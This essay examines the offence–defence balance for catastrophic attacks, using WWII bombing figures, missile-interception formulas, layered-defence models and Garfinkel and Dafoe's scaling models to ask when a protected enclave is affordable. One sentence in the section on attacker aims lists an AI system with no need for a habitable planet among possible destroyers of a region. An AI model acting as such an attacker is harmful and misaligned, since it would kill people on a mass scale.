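# Offence and defence in catastrophic attacks: when a protected enclave can be afforded

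## What the question is and the ideas it rests on

The offence–defence balance, a concept from the study of war, compares what an attacker must spend to reach an objective with what a defender must spend to prevent it. Political scientists developed it to explain when states invade one another, and other researchers have since applied it to cyberattacks, missile defence, biological weapons and artificial intelligence. One application concerns attacks so severe that the region they hit does not recover. A small, well-protected place within that region might still survive. Whether it would, and whether anyone could afford the protection, depends on prices as well as engineering.

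The attacks on Nagasaki show how widely the damage from an attack can vary. In the twelve months before 9 August 1945, 136 planes dropped 343 tons of bombs on the city in five raids. According to the official American study, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (1946), those raids destroyed or badly damaged 276 residential buildings and 21 industrial ones, and left the city "comparatively intact". On 9 August, one atomic bomb killed between 35,000 and 40,000 people, injured about the same number, and almost completely devastated 1.8 square miles.

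The gap was similar elsewhere in Japan. Across 93 conventional attacks on Japanese cities, the average raid took 173 planes and killed 1,850 people. The Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that the Americans would have needed 210 B-29 bombers carrying ordinary explosives and incendiaries to match the Hiroshima bomb. But the fire raid on Tokyo in March 1945, which used 279 planes and no nuclear weapon, left 83,600 people dead or missing. Whether an attack is damaging or destroying therefore depends on whether the place can absorb the harm, not on the type of weapon. The harm from damaging attacks adds up piece by piece and people can repair it, while a single successful destroying attack ends the place as a functioning community.

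By that definition, even Hiroshima is a borderline case. The bomb killed about 30 percent of the population and seriously injured another 30 percent. Over 90 percent of the city's doctors were casualties, and only 3 of its 45 civilian hospitals remained usable. Yet most of the surviving districts had electric power the next day, trains ran the day after that, and 137,000 people were living in the city by November. Large factories on the outskirts, which normally accounted for nearly three-quarters of industrial output, could have restarted within 30 days. Much of this recovery depended on the rest of the country being intact. The army opened its buildings and shared its dispersed supplies, most of the homeless found shelter in the countryside, and effective medical help came from elsewhere, though it came late. If the surrounding area had also been destroyed, the survivors would have had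 only what was already in the city.

An enclave is a bounded place or group, from one shelter to an island state, which its people protect so that it survives when its surroundings do not. Nagasaki had a crude version in its tunnel shelters, which had room for about 30 percent of the population. People in the tunnels escaped injury unless they were exposed in the entrance shaft. However, only about 400 people were inside, because the raid signal sounded seven minutes after the explosion. An enclave therefore needs a warning that gives people time to get inside, as well as a shelter that protects them.

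The question is whether people can protect an enclave against a catastrophic attack for less than it costs to attack it. The phrase "costs to attack" has a technical history, and "for less" has more than one meaning, so both need defining.

### The offence–defence balance

The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the modern version of the offence-defence balance in a 1978 article on how states that want only security can end up threatening each other. As Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) summarise it in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Jervis held that the ease of attack depends on how well money spent on attack performs against money spent on defence, and on the advantage of moving first. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann later argued for treating first-strike advantage as a separate concept, and Garfinkel and Dafoe accept this. The separation suits enclaves, since most of them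 cannot strike first.

Sean Lynn-Jones gave the plainest statement of the spending comparison in 1995. If a state must invest $3 million in military capabilities to mount a successful offensive against a state that has invested $1 million and adopted a defensive strategy, the balance is 3:1. The larger the first number, the harder it is for the attacker. Glaser and Kaufmann's 1998 definition sounds almost the same. They divide the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

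Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that Lynn-Jones's definition implies a fixed ratio, while Glaser and Kaufmann's ties the ratio to what the defender has actually deployed, so it can change as the defender spends more. Under a fixed ratio, if $3 million just offsets $1 million, then $6 million must just offset $2 million. The ratio often does change, and the direction matters a good deal to anyone planning a large defence. Both definitions also treat victory as a yes-or-no outcome that follows with certainty from the sums invested.

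To relax that last assumption, Garfinkel and Dafoe use a function F(A, D), which gives the degree of success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. For a chosen level of success, S*, the balance is the smallest A for which F(A, D) equals S*, divided by D. (They use the inverse, D/A, so that a larger number means an easier attack; the order here follows Lynn-Jones.) S* is useful because whoever does the calculation has to state how much success is too much.

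Nobody has measured the balance precisely, but we have a clear idea of how to. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, imagined an annual exercise at the US Army's main training ground in California. The defending commander gets a fixed sum and buys whatever weapons and troops seem best at current prices. The attacking commander gets more money each round until the attack succeeds at a chosen rate, such as 70 percent, 90 percent or every time. The balance is the ratio of the attacker's budget at that point to the defender's.

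The choice between 70 and 90 percent hardly matters to Lynn-Jones as long as it stays the same from year to year, because the aim is to see a trend. It matters much more for an enclave. An army that loses one engagement in ten is doing well, but people in a shelter that fails one time in ten may not survive the first failure. The exercise would therefore have to stop at a far lower rate of success for the attacker, and the same equipment would then produce a ratio much less favourable to the defender.

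### Why there is no single balance

Changing the objective usually changes the answer more than changing S* does. Garfinkel and Dafoe hold that an offence-defence balance exists only relative to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors, and that most discussion of "the" balance through history is about European states trying to capture territory.

An essay on the blog The Course Correct illustrates this with invented countries, where the same armies and technology produce four different balances. One country wants to seize half of a mountainous neighbour and must spend three times what the neighbour spends on defence, a balance of 3:1. If it wants the whole country, the neighbour has to spread its small population thinly, and the balance falls to 1:1. Against a different neighbour with a long, exposed coast, the invader needs to spend only half as much as the defender. If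 the mountainous country attacks instead, its balance as the attacker may be 1:6.

The objectives that matter for enclaves differ from one another more than conquering half a country differs from conquering all of it. To take and hold territory, an attacker has to beat an army and then stay. An attacker may be able to disable a city without doing either, by wrecking its hospitals, water supply and power, and the defender spends money on interceptors and repair crews. To kill everyone in a shelter, the attacker has to find it and then either get something through its walls or air supply or keep the occupants inside until the food runs out, while the defender pays for concrete, filters and stores. At Nagasaki, a single bomb disabled much of the city far more cheaply than any conventional raid could have, but it did not reach the people deep in the tunnels.

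The German flying bombs of 1944 show how much the value of a defence depends on its objective. Time's *The Score for Robots* reported British figures of 8,000 bombs launched in 80 days, of which 2,300 reached British targets and killed 5,817 people. Leakage, the share of attacking weapons that gets past the defence, was therefore about 29 percent, and each bomb that arrived killed roughly two and a half people on average. Britain could keep fighting despite those losses, but its fighters and guns, with the same success rate, would have protected nothing if each of the 2,300 bombs had carried a nuclear warhead.

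Scholars also disagree about whether the offence-defence balance describes the whole world or a particular pair of opponents. Lynn-Jones distinguishes four versions. In the narrowest, the technology available at a given time sets one value for the whole world. The others add geography, nationalism, domestic politics or military skill, and each addition makes the balance more specific to one pair of opponents. The worldwide version appeals to theorists because it gives them a single value to compare across decades. It seems close to useless for an enclave, because a remote island and a city basement face the same global technology but have very different chances of surviving an attack.

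Lynn-Jones also defines a state's security as one minus the probability that it "will be conquered or destroyed". This is reasonable for a theory of states, since either outcome ends the state. But planning an enclave requires separating the two objectives this definition combines, preventing conquest and preventing destruction. Most people survive the conquest of their country, and a shelter designed only to keep them alive may do nothing to stop the conquest.

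The Course Correct's example has one more complication. The exposed coastal country has secretly stockpiled contagious weapons but has never used them, for fear that the disease would come back across the border. Its neighbour then builds impenetrable walls against invasion, which remove that fear and make a biological attack easier. The example is contrived, but sealed enclaves could in principle have the same effect, because whoever controls a good one has less to lose from a pathogen outside it. A complete account of the balance between offence and defence would have to include attackers who own shelters.

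### Three meanings of "cheap"

People who call a defence cheap may mean that it costs less than the attack, that the defender has the money for it, or that it costs less than the loss it prevents. These are separate tests, as a small invented example can show.

A town of 2,000 people is considering a shelter that costs $40 million, but it can raise only $25 million. An attacker would have to spend $100 million to defeat the shelter. In an attack, the shelter would save 1,500 lives, which the town values at $10 million each, or $15 billion in all. The town estimates a 1 in 100 chance of an attack during the shelter's working life, so the expected loss prevented is $150 million.

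The shelter costs less than half as much as the attack and about a quarter of the loss it prevents, but the town still cannot afford to build it because its budget is $15 million short. An outside grant would cover the shortfall without any change to the weapons or the shelter.

If the town receives the grant but the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss prevented drops to $1.5 million. The shelter is then a poor purchase, even though the town can afford it and the attacker would have to outspend the town. The break-even chance is 1 in 375. Nobody is likely to know the probability of a catastrophic attack that accurately, so honest people will disagree most on this test.

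If the odds stay as they were originally but a new weapon can defeat the shelter for $10 million, the defender spends four dollars for each dollar of attack. Whether the shelter is still worth building depends on the attacker's target. If the attacker wants this town in particular, spending $10 million removes the protection, and the shelter no longer prevents the $150 million loss. If the attacker is aiming at the region and has no interest in one shelter, they won't spend the extra money and the shelter will still protect the town.

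Comparing an enclave's costs with the attacker's matters most when the attacker is choosing targets and can keep adding weapons. It is less useful for weapons that do not single out their victims. Somebody who releases a contagious pathogen pays once, however many enclaves exist, and any division of that cost among the enclaves would be arbitrary. It is better to compare what an enclave pays for protection with the extra amount the attacker would have to spend to reach that enclave too.

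Defenders have accepted using more resources than their attackers before. According to Time, the Allies lost 2,900 airmen and 450 planes and used 100,000 tons of bombs in 18 months of counterattacks on the flying-bomb coast. The flying bomb had no crew and carried a one-ton charge, so the Allies very likely used more resources on these attacks than Germany used on the bombs. They had the resources to do so, and they judged that the damage from the bombs was worth preventing.

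### Who has asked, and how to reach an answer

Cold War planners were the first to take up the question. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey was discussing shelters and the decentralisation of cities by June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima. Two decades later economists were working on it too. In *Strategy, Arms Control, and the Deployment of Defensive Weapons Systems*, Rothenberg (1967) set out to examine how the size and make-up of military forces and the strategies for using them affect each other. A defence that looks affordable against an opponent's current arsenal may not be affordable if the opponent changes that arsenal in response.

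A smaller group of people designs refuges against pandemics, such as an island that can close its borders or a building with filtered air and stored food. Sometimes they plan for a natural outbreak, which has no attacker with a budget to exhaust. They then weigh the refuge's cost against what it would save rather than against an attacker's spending.

The most recent interest comes from people who debate advanced AI and biotechnology. The Course Correct cites several of them, including Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who has written that there is an asymmetry between attack and defence in biology and that future technology could conceivably shift the balance towards defence. The programmer Vitalik Buterin wants to speed up protective technologies in general, an approach he calls defensive acceleration. The essay describes some of this thinking as promising and much of it as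 careless, because it treats defence as a single condition that a society either has or lacks.

That criticism also applies to enclaves, and it suggests an order for assessing them. The first step is to define the loss, because neither S* nor the balance can be calculated until someone has said what would count as the end of the place. The second is to find the cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender must spend to cancel one extra dollar of attack. In Lynn-Jones's example it would be about 33 cents, provided the 3:1 ratio holds at every level of spending. The third is to find real prices for each type of attack separately, because a roof that stops a drone does nothing about a virus. The fourth is to assess endurance, because a shelter that survives the blast but runs out of water in the second week has only postponed the loss. The last step is to forecast how all these figures will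 change while the enclave is in use, which can't be done until they have been worked out.

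## Deciding what counts as a loss: destruction or damage

The distinction between damaging and destroying attacks gives two rules for counting a loss. Under the damage rule, if every weapon that arrives does about the same harm, a defence that stops 90 percent of the weapons prevents 90 percent of the harm. Under the destruction rule, the value of a defence depends on its chance of stopping every weapon.

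Israel could use the damage rule when Iran attacked it in April 2024. About half of Iran's roughly 120 ballistic missiles failed at launch or in flight, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of whether the United States could stop nuclear missiles from North Korea. Of the other 60, about ten hit their targets and perhaps ten more landed wide, which suggests that Israel and its allies intercepted 60 to 80 percent. The damage was minimal, so the defence counted as a success. As with the flying bombs of 1944, the same rate would have been far too low against nuclear weapons, since a single warhead over a major American city could kill a million people, by the study's estimate.

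Air defence before 1945 worked under the damage rule. The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in *Implications for Military Policy* (1946) that before the atomic bomb, people could imagine air defence keeping pace with attack or even overtaking it. Long-range rockets baffled the defenders, but the rockets were very expensive for inaccurate, single-use weapons.

The right rule for counting a loss depends on the target as well as the warhead. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, observes that military forces can probably keep functioning if a few missiles with nuclear, chemical or biological warheads land nearby. Most leaders would not tolerate even one such missile on an allied city. A battery of interceptors could therefore be good enough for an air base but far too weak for the town beside it.

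The difference between the rules grows with the size of the attack. Suppose an attacker sends 100 weapons and the defence stops each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. On average ten arrive, and the chance that none arrives is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. To have a 90 percent chance of no arrivals, the defence must stop each weapon with a probability of about 99.9 percent, which means cutting leakage a hundredfold, from one weapon in ten to one in a thousand. Against 1,000 weapons, the required probability rises to about 99.99 percent.

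### What each rule costs

A formula from missile defence turns these percentages into numbers of interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe take it from a textbook by Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress:

E[hits] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

A is the number of attacking missiles and D the number of interceptors. The defender divides the interceptors evenly, so each missile faces D/A of them. P is the chance that one interceptor destroys the missile it is aimed at, so the chance that every interceptor aimed at a given missile misses is (1 − P)^(D/A). Q is the chance that a missile hits its target if no interceptor stops it. E[hits] is the expected number of hits, the average over many repetitions of the same attack.

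This example assumes P = 0.5 and Q = 1. The value for P is realistic and perhaps generous. Scientific American's *We Can't Count on Missile Defense to Defeat Incoming Nukes* analysed all 19 tests of the Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the American system against intercontinental missiles, and found no basis for expecting its interceptors to work more than about half the time.

Under the damage rule, leakage is held to 10 percent when 0.5^(D/A) = 0.1, which gives a D/A of about 3.3 interceptors per missile. This ratio is the same for any size of attack, so the defender needs about 330 interceptors against 100 missiles and 3,300 against 1,000.

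Under the destruction rule, the defender has to keep the number of hits low, whatever share of the attack they represent. An average of 0.1 hits gives roughly a 90 percent chance of no hits. Keeping the average that low takes about 10 interceptors per missile against 100 missiles (1,000 in total) and 13.3 per missile against 1,000 missiles (13,300 in total). A tenfold larger attack therefore requires more than thirteen times as many interceptors, though this pattern may not hold for other kinds of weapon.

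Better interceptors reduce the number needed under both rules. Wilkening reports that designers in the 1990s hoped for a P of 0.80 to 0.85. At 0.8, the damage rule requires 1.4 interceptors per missile, while the destruction rule requires 4.3 per missile against 100 missiles and 5.7 against 1,000. But with these two targets, the destruction rule requires three times as many interceptors as the damage rule against 100 missiles, and four times as many against 1,000, whatever the value of P.

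Interceptors come in whole numbers, so the counts must be rounded up. With P = 0.5 and the same number fired at every missile, 3.3, 10 and 13.3 interceptors per missile become 4, 10 and 14. A defender can use slightly fewer by varying the number fired at each missile. Firing three interceptors at 60 of the missiles and four at the other 40 uses 340 and lets ten missiles through on average.

Even small attacks are hard to stop completely. In *No, Missile Defense Will Not Work 97% of the Time*, the Union of Concerned Scientists considered four interceptors per missile, each with a 40 to 50 percent chance of working. A lone missile would get through 6 to 13 percent of the time, and at least one of five missiles would get through 28 to 50 percent of the time.

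The formula also assumes that the defender fires all its interceptors at once, but waiting to see what the first shots achieved can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose the defender fires three interceptors at each of 100 missiles, then seven more at each missile still flying. On average 12 or 13 missiles survive the first round, so the defender uses about 390 interceptors instead of 1,000 for the same protection, though it would want spares in case more survive. This tactic requires time for a second round and a reliable way to tell whether the first one worked. Wilkening calculated that it would also require four to nine launch sites to cover the continental United States, which would cancel the saving for a small national defence.

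Decoys, by contrast, raise the defender's cost. The formula assumes that every object the defender shoots at is a real missile. If each of the 100 missiles releases two decoys that the defender can't tell from the warhead, there are 300 targets, and the defender needs 3,000 interceptors instead of 1,000.

### Why extra layers stop helping

The most important assumption is that the layers of defence fail independently. When they do, their leakage rates multiply, which makes layering very effective. In Wilkening's example, two layers that each stop 97 percent of warheads together stop about 99.9 percent, enough for a 90 percent chance of stopping all 100 of 100 warheads.

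Lohn (2025) makes the same point about computer networks in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*. If each of n layers fails with probability p, and N attackers try independently, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − p^n)^N. With ten weak layers that each fail 43 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of five attackers gets through is about 1 in 1,000. By the same formula, 27 such layers would protect as well against five million attackers.

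Layers that share weaknesses are more likely to all fail together. *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) represents this with a dependence factor, f, which multiplies the chance of total failure once for each layer after the first. Three independent layers that each fail 10 percent of the time all fail together once in 1,000 attempts. With f = 2, they all fail four times in 1,000. In this model, adding a fourth layer would still cut that rate to a fifth.

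Common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several layers at once, is worse because it sets a minimum leakage that more interceptors cannot reduce. If c is the chance of a shared fault, P is the chance that a single interceptor otherwise succeeds, and n is the number of interceptors fired at a missile, leakage is c + (1 − c)(1 − P)^n. Adding interceptors shrinks only the second term. With P = 0.5 and c = 1 percent, ten interceptors per missile leave leakage of about 1.1 percent, and twenty leave almost exactly 1 percent. Against 100 missiles, that means at least one hit on average, ten times the target of 0.1, however many interceptors the defender buys.

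Wilkening's own model has the same upper limit. His examples of shared faults include failing to detect a warhead, mistaking it for a decoy, and losing the link that sends interceptors tracking data. If the defence avoids such faults for 99 percent of warheads, its chance of stopping every warhead is below 80 percent in any attack of more than 22.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* describes at least two faults in American interceptors that appear to have been common to a whole design, one in a guidance unit and one in the batteries. The Los Angeles Times' *There's a flaw in the homeland missile defense system* (2017) reported on a foreign object in one unit. Independent experts thought it pointed to a weakness in all 34 older interceptors, more than 90 percent of the fleet at the time. The Pentagon maintained that no correction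 was needed. If the experts were right, firing four of the older interceptors at one missile would have given much less protection than the formula suggests.

The same problem arises inside a shelter. If three air filters in a row depend on one fan and one generator, a power cut disables all three, and a hand-cranked fan would help more than a fourth filter. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of safety at the Large Hadron Collider, warns that multiplying the probabilities along a chain of failures can be inadequate when systems are linked or their failures share causes. Using different equipment in each layer lowers the minimum failure probability set by shared faults, but people may not know by how much. In Wilkening's two-layer defence against 100 warheads, faults common to both layers have to stay below about 0.1 percent, and he says there are few ways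 to test for them under realistic wartime conditions.

The risk also depends on whether a fault affects missiles one at a time or all together. Suppose each of 100 missiles has a 1 percent chance of getting past the defence. If those chances are independent, there is a 63 percent chance of at least one hit. If they all come from a single fault that disables the entire defence one time in a hundred, the chance of any hit is only 1 percent, but all 100 missiles arrive when the fault occurs. Average leakage is 1 percent in both cases. People in a shelter that one hit would destroy are much safer if the risk comes from the single fault, while a region that could survive five hits but not 100 is safer if the chances are independent.

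### No repair and no second attempt

Defenders under the damage rule can improve during a war. On the night of 15 June 1944, Germany launched 244 flying bombs at London. British fighters, guns and balloons brought down 33 of them (14 percent) and 70 landed on the city, according to Group Captain John Alexander in the *Air and Space Power Review*. Britain then reorganised its defences. *Time* credited fighters with 1,900 bombs and guns with 1,500 over the whole campaign, about 42 percent of those launched. Because London survived the early attacks, Britain could improve its defences, repair houses and replace guns between raids.

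Some defences depend on that interval. In Lohn's 2025 model, attackers learn from each attempt, and a layer they have beaten stays beaten until the defender notices. With fifteen layers that each take about 20 attempts to break, and a 5 percent chance of detection at each attempt, the chance of a breach stays below 5 percent even against 100,000 attackers, because the defender repairs every layer after catching an intruder. But an attacker who escapes detection and needs only one failed attempt to learn how to beat each layer gets through ten layers in twenty attempts. An enclave can repair and learn only after attacks that fail, and the attacker may learn from those attacks too.

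Designers often don't learn how well a defence works until it is first used in battle. After the 1991 Gulf War, early claims were that the American Patriot system had intercepted 96 percent of Iraqi Scud missiles. Wilkening notes that a later government investigation found evidence for only 9 percent. The Iraqi missiles were so poorly built that they broke up and swerved by accident, which made them harder for the Patriot to intercept. Israel and Saudi Arabia survived the Patriot's failures because the Scuds carried conventional warheads.

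Testing in peacetime can replace only some of this experience. To show with 95 percent confidence that a defence stops 99.9 percent of weapons, testers would need about 3,000 successes in a row. A perfect record in 19 tests would show only that it stops more than about 85 percent. James Wells, a co-chair of the American Physical Society study, said in remarks reported by the American Institute of Physics that a defence is effective only if people can feel assured that millions will not die. A few dozen trials cannot provide that assurance, so the case for an enclave has to rest partly on testing its components separately and on simple designs with few ways to fail.

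### What the attacker wants to keep

A conqueror usually wants farms, ports and factories, and people to work in them, or at least ground its troops can stand on. This limits which weapons it will use and gives it a reason to stop when the defenders surrender.

An attacker with no use for the land has none of these limits and does not need to occupy it. It can choose weapons that contaminate the ground for years, and it can keep attacking after the region has stopped fighting back. Accuracy also matters less, because a near miss that poisons the area may be enough, which pushes Q towards 1 in the missile formula. A state that wanted to destroy a rival permanently, a group that wanted mass death, or an AI system that did not need a habitable planet might behave this way. Ratios such as 3:1, which come from wars of conquest, are therefore a poor guide to how much force such an attacker would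 need.

Some restraint may remain even then. The attacker may fear retaliation, or fallout and disease that spread back to its own people. An enclave beside a port or a mine that the attacker wants to use also has some protection. But the defender doesn't control any of this, and it can disappear with a change of government. It is safer to assume that the attacker's restraint makes an attack less likely than to count on it as part of the defence once an attack has begun.

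### Cases between the two rules

Many regions could survive one or several hits, but not dozens. The table shows how many interceptors per missile the defender needs as the region's tolerance changes, again with P = 0.5 and Q = 1. In the last three rows, the region has about a 90 percent chance of avoiding the named outcome.

| What the defender must prevent | Against 100 missiles | Against 1,000 missiles |
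|---|---|---|
| Average leakage above 10 percent | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Six or more hits | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Two or more hits | 7.6 | 10.9 |
| Any hit | 10.0 | 13.3 |

Defending a region against 100 missiles takes about 25% fewer interceptors if the region can survive one hit, and 50% fewer if it can survive five. Spending on hospitals, dispersed stores and spare generators may therefore protect a region more cheaply than buying more interceptors, but it doesn't help a shelter that a direct hit would destroy.

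Official requirements for defences have sometimes fallen between the two rules. Wilkening cites an American requirement for 95 percent confidence of destroying at least 95 percent of the attacking warheads, which allows one warhead in an attack of 20 to get through. He calculates that a defence that just met this requirement would have only about a two-in-three chance of stopping all 20.

An attack can also be too small to destroy its target. Suppose six hits would destroy a region and its defence stops 90 percent of missiles. The region has about a 99 percent chance of surviving an attack by 20 missiles, but only about a 6 percent chance of surviving 100, although the leakage rate is the same. A defence built only to limit damage can therefore prevent destruction as long as the attacker's arsenal stays small. Anyone relying on it needs to know how quickly the attacker could build more missiles.

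Finally, a region can be destroyed in parts. If an attacker aims ten missiles at each of ten towns, and a single hit would destroy a town, the 340 interceptors that hold average leakage to 10 percent have almost no chance of saving every town. But each town has about a 35 percent chance of escaping, so three or four survive on average. If the region counts as lost unless every town survives, the defence has failed, even though it fully protected the people in the surviving towns.

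The defender can do better by leaving some towns undefended. If it fires seven interceptors at each missile heading for four chosen towns, six at each one heading for a fifth, and none at the rest, it uses the same 340 and saves four or five towns on average. This works only if the attacker doesn't know which towns are defended. An attacker who knew could send one missile to each undefended town and divide the other 95 among the five defended ones, and on average fewer than one town would survive.

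## Measuring the cost ratio as both sides spend more

When a missile attack grows tenfold, a defender who cannot tolerate a single hit needs more than ten times as many interceptors, so growth on both sides helps the attacker. In some other conflicts, the advantage passes to the defender once spending is high enough. Garfinkel and Dafoe try to explain when this happens, which matters for enclaves because a defence that looks hopeless when both sides spend little may be cheap when both spend more.

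Besides the budget ratio described earlier, a second measure fixes the ratio between the two sides' investments and gives the attacker's success as spending grows. If the defender invests R times as much as the attacker, the success function F(A, D) becomes F(D/R, D). When R = 1, the two sides invest equally, and the function shows how the attacker's success changes when both double their investment.

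A balance has offensive scaling if the attacker does better as both sides' investments grow in step, and defensive scaling if the attacker does worse. Garfinkel and Dafoe use the term OD-scaling for a balance that favours offence at first and defence later. Investment can mean dollars, military capability or the sacrifice each side makes. Their examples count capability, such as troops or software flaws found, so a planner still has to multiply by the price of each unit to get the cost.

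Increased spending by both sides can favour the defender. For example, attackers can walk round a wall that covers half a border, so a complete wall is worth far more than twice as much as half of one. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

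### A ground invasion

The invasion model has a front with N points where the attacker might strike. Only M troops can fight usefully at any one point, because more would get in each other's way. The attacker has to outnumber the defender B to one to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its D troops evenly, with D/N at each point. The attacker fills as many points as it can to the limit of M troops. The force that gets through at each point is the attacker's force there minus B × D/N, or zero if that is negative. The attacker's success is the total across all points.

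Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with ten points and a two-to-one requirement. They set M = 1, so the attacker can fit at most one unit at a single point. If each side has one unit, the defender has 0.1 at every point, the attacker puts its whole force at one, and 0.8 units get through. With two units each, 1.2 get through, and with four, 0.8. With five units each, the defender has half a unit at every point, and nothing gets through. The attacker would need more than one unit at a single point, so extra troops cannot help.

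The ratio of the attacker's force to the defender's also falls and then rises. To get one unit through, the attacker needs 1.4 times the defender's force when the defender has one unit, 0.9 times when it has two, and 2.2 times when it has 4.5. If the defender has more than 4.5 units, the attacker cannot get a unit through, however large its force.

The ratio is worse for the defender if any breakthrough would destroy the enclave. By the same formula, the attacker then needs only slightly more than a fifth of the defender's force, whether the defender has one unit or four. This doesn't improve until the defender has five units, which close the front completely. A community that can afford only four of the five units should probably spend the money on something else.

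More detailed work supports the general pattern. The military writer Basil Liddell Hart argued in 1960 that a front needs a minimum density of troops, below which an attacker can concentrate on the gaps. In a 1991 model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, larger forces also help the attacker at first and the defender later. The Normandy landings fit the pattern too. Allied deception made Germany spread its troops over many possible landing sites. With much larger forces on both sides, Germany could have defended every plausible site more comfortably, while the Allies would have had little room to land more troops at once, since Sword Beach was already congested.

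### Flaws in software

The second model concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the people responsible for the software do not. The system has N flaws. Each unit of effort finds one, and the two sides search independently. A flaw that both sides find is useless to the attacker, because the defender repairs it. As long as neither side's effort exceeds N, the attacker's expected number of zero days is:

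E[S] = A × (N − D)/N

The table applies this to a system with ten flaws. The third column gives the chance that the attacker has at least one zero day if the number of flaws each side finds equals its effort. The last column gives the cost-exchange ratio, which in this model is (N − D)/A.

| Effort by each side | Average zero days | Chance of at least one | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
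| 2 | 1.6 | 98% | 4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% | 1 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% | 0.11 |

At an effort of two, the defender has to add four units to cancel one more unit of attack, but at nine it has to add only about a ninth of a unit. The software and the searchers' skill are the same in both cases, so a single observed cost-exchange ratio is a poor guide to what the next dollar of defence will achieve.

The third column shows the danger under the destruction rule, where a single zero day would be fatal. Raising the effort on both sides from two to nine reduces the danger only from 98 to 90 percent, because at nine the defender has still missed one flaw and the attacker has found nine of the ten. Only the tenth unit of effort makes the system safe. Nearly all the defender's benefit therefore comes at the end, whereas under the damage rule it grows steadily up to full coverage.

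The model leaves out several things that could change the result. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws that defenders find, which would make most defensive searching a waste. The model supports his conclusion when both sides search little, but not when the defender finds nearly everything. If both sides use similar automated tools, they may find the same flaws, which helps the defender. Each update to real software also introduces new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that automated searching would decisively favour defenders only if they could find most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

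### When full coverage is possible

Both models divide the attack surface (all the routes an attack could take) into separate points. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together guarantee OD-scaling, though it can also occur without them. The defence must win at any point it covers fully. Some level of spending must be enough to cover every point fully. At lower levels, the attacker must be able to find gaps. Finally, the attack as a whole must succeed if it succeeds substantially at any point, and fail if it fails at all of them.

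An enclave meets the last condition almost by definition. It is harder to tell whether its attack surface is finite and small enough to cover. An engineer could list the openings of a sealed building on one page (doors, air intakes, water pipes, drains and cables), but nobody could do this for an open city with a million residents and thousands of daily deliveries. Even a short list is no use if the defence loses at a point it has covered. A good filter can protect an air intake against particles, but an ordinary roof will not stop a nuclear warhead, even if it is well sealed. The list also has to include routes nobody has used before, and it grows whenever the enclave admits a visitor or installs new software.

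A circular enclave with a radius of one kilometre needs about 6 kilometres of fence, and one with a radius of ten kilometres needs about 63. The larger one has a hundred times the area, so at the same population density its fence costs a tenth as much per resident. But the smaller one needs only a tenth of the money to complete its fence, which may determine whether it can have a complete one. Neither size helps against routes of attack that people bring with them, such as deliveries and infections, because those grow with the population.

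Garfinkel and Dafoe expect missile defence to fail the test. In their example of a warship under attack, an interceptor stops the missile if it hits, but interceptors sometimes miss, which leaves gaps in the defence. Full coverage would require enough interceptors to block every path to the ship. That many interceptors would interfere with and might destroy one another, and a ship can carry and launch only a limited number. Without saturation, the interceptor formula applies at every scale, and the number of hits on the ship grows in proportion to the attack. With one interceptor per missile and a 50 percent success rate, ten missiles produce five hits and 1,000 produce 500.

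Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might pass this test against drone swarms. Defensive drones can hover, coordinate their positions and attack several incoming drones in turn, so a large enough group might fill the air around the place they protect. They call this "plausible but far from certain", and it matters less if guns shoot down most of the attacking drones.

A compact target would help the defender here too. Suppose each defending drone can guard a patch of sky 100 metres by 100 metres. A dome with a radius of one kilometre has about 630 patches, and one with a radius of ten kilometres has about 63,000. One drone per patch would not be enough, because the attacker could send its whole swarm through a single patch, as the army in the invasion model does. The defender would need enough drones in every patch to beat the largest group that could fit through it.

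All these models have only one round and leave out reinforcements, repair and second salvos. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that including these would not usually change the pattern, but they haven't studied this in depth.

### More attempts and more layers

Besides saturation, a defender can benefit from scale through reusable defences. Engaging a missile uses up an interceptor, but a wall or a password check is still there for the next attempt, so reusable defences make it much cheaper to face more attacks.

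Lohn shows how the cost ratio changes as both sides spend more, using the layered defence described earlier, in which each layer fails with probability p. If L is the acceptable chance of a breach and both L and p^n are small, n layers can withstand about L/p^n independent attempts. The number of layers needed is therefore about ln(N/L)/ln(1/p), where N is now the number of attempts. With layers that fail 43 percent of the time, each extra layer lets the defence withstand 2.3 times as many attempts, so withstanding ten times as many takes between two and three more layers. If each attempt and each layer has a fixed price, every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the attacker's cost by ten but adds only the price of those extra layers to the defender's.

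Layers can also work by delaying an intruder until somebody notices. If detecting an intruder takes, on average, as long as the intruder needs to beat one layer, the chance of passing n layers undetected is e^−n. Lohn calculates that about 20 layers would then keep the chance of any breach in a million attempts near 1 in 1,000. If attackers and defenders both became a million times faster, attackers could make a trillion attempts in the same time, and by the same formula the defender would need about 35 layers. Falling slightly behind the attackers is a more serious problem for the defender, because if the attackers alone became twice as fast, the number of layers needed would double to about 40.

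The result is similar for attackers who learn from failure. In the earlier case of fifteen layers and 100,000 attackers, doubling the number of layers reduces the chance of a breach from just under 5 percent to a few in 100 million. Doubling the number of attackers as well makes little difference.

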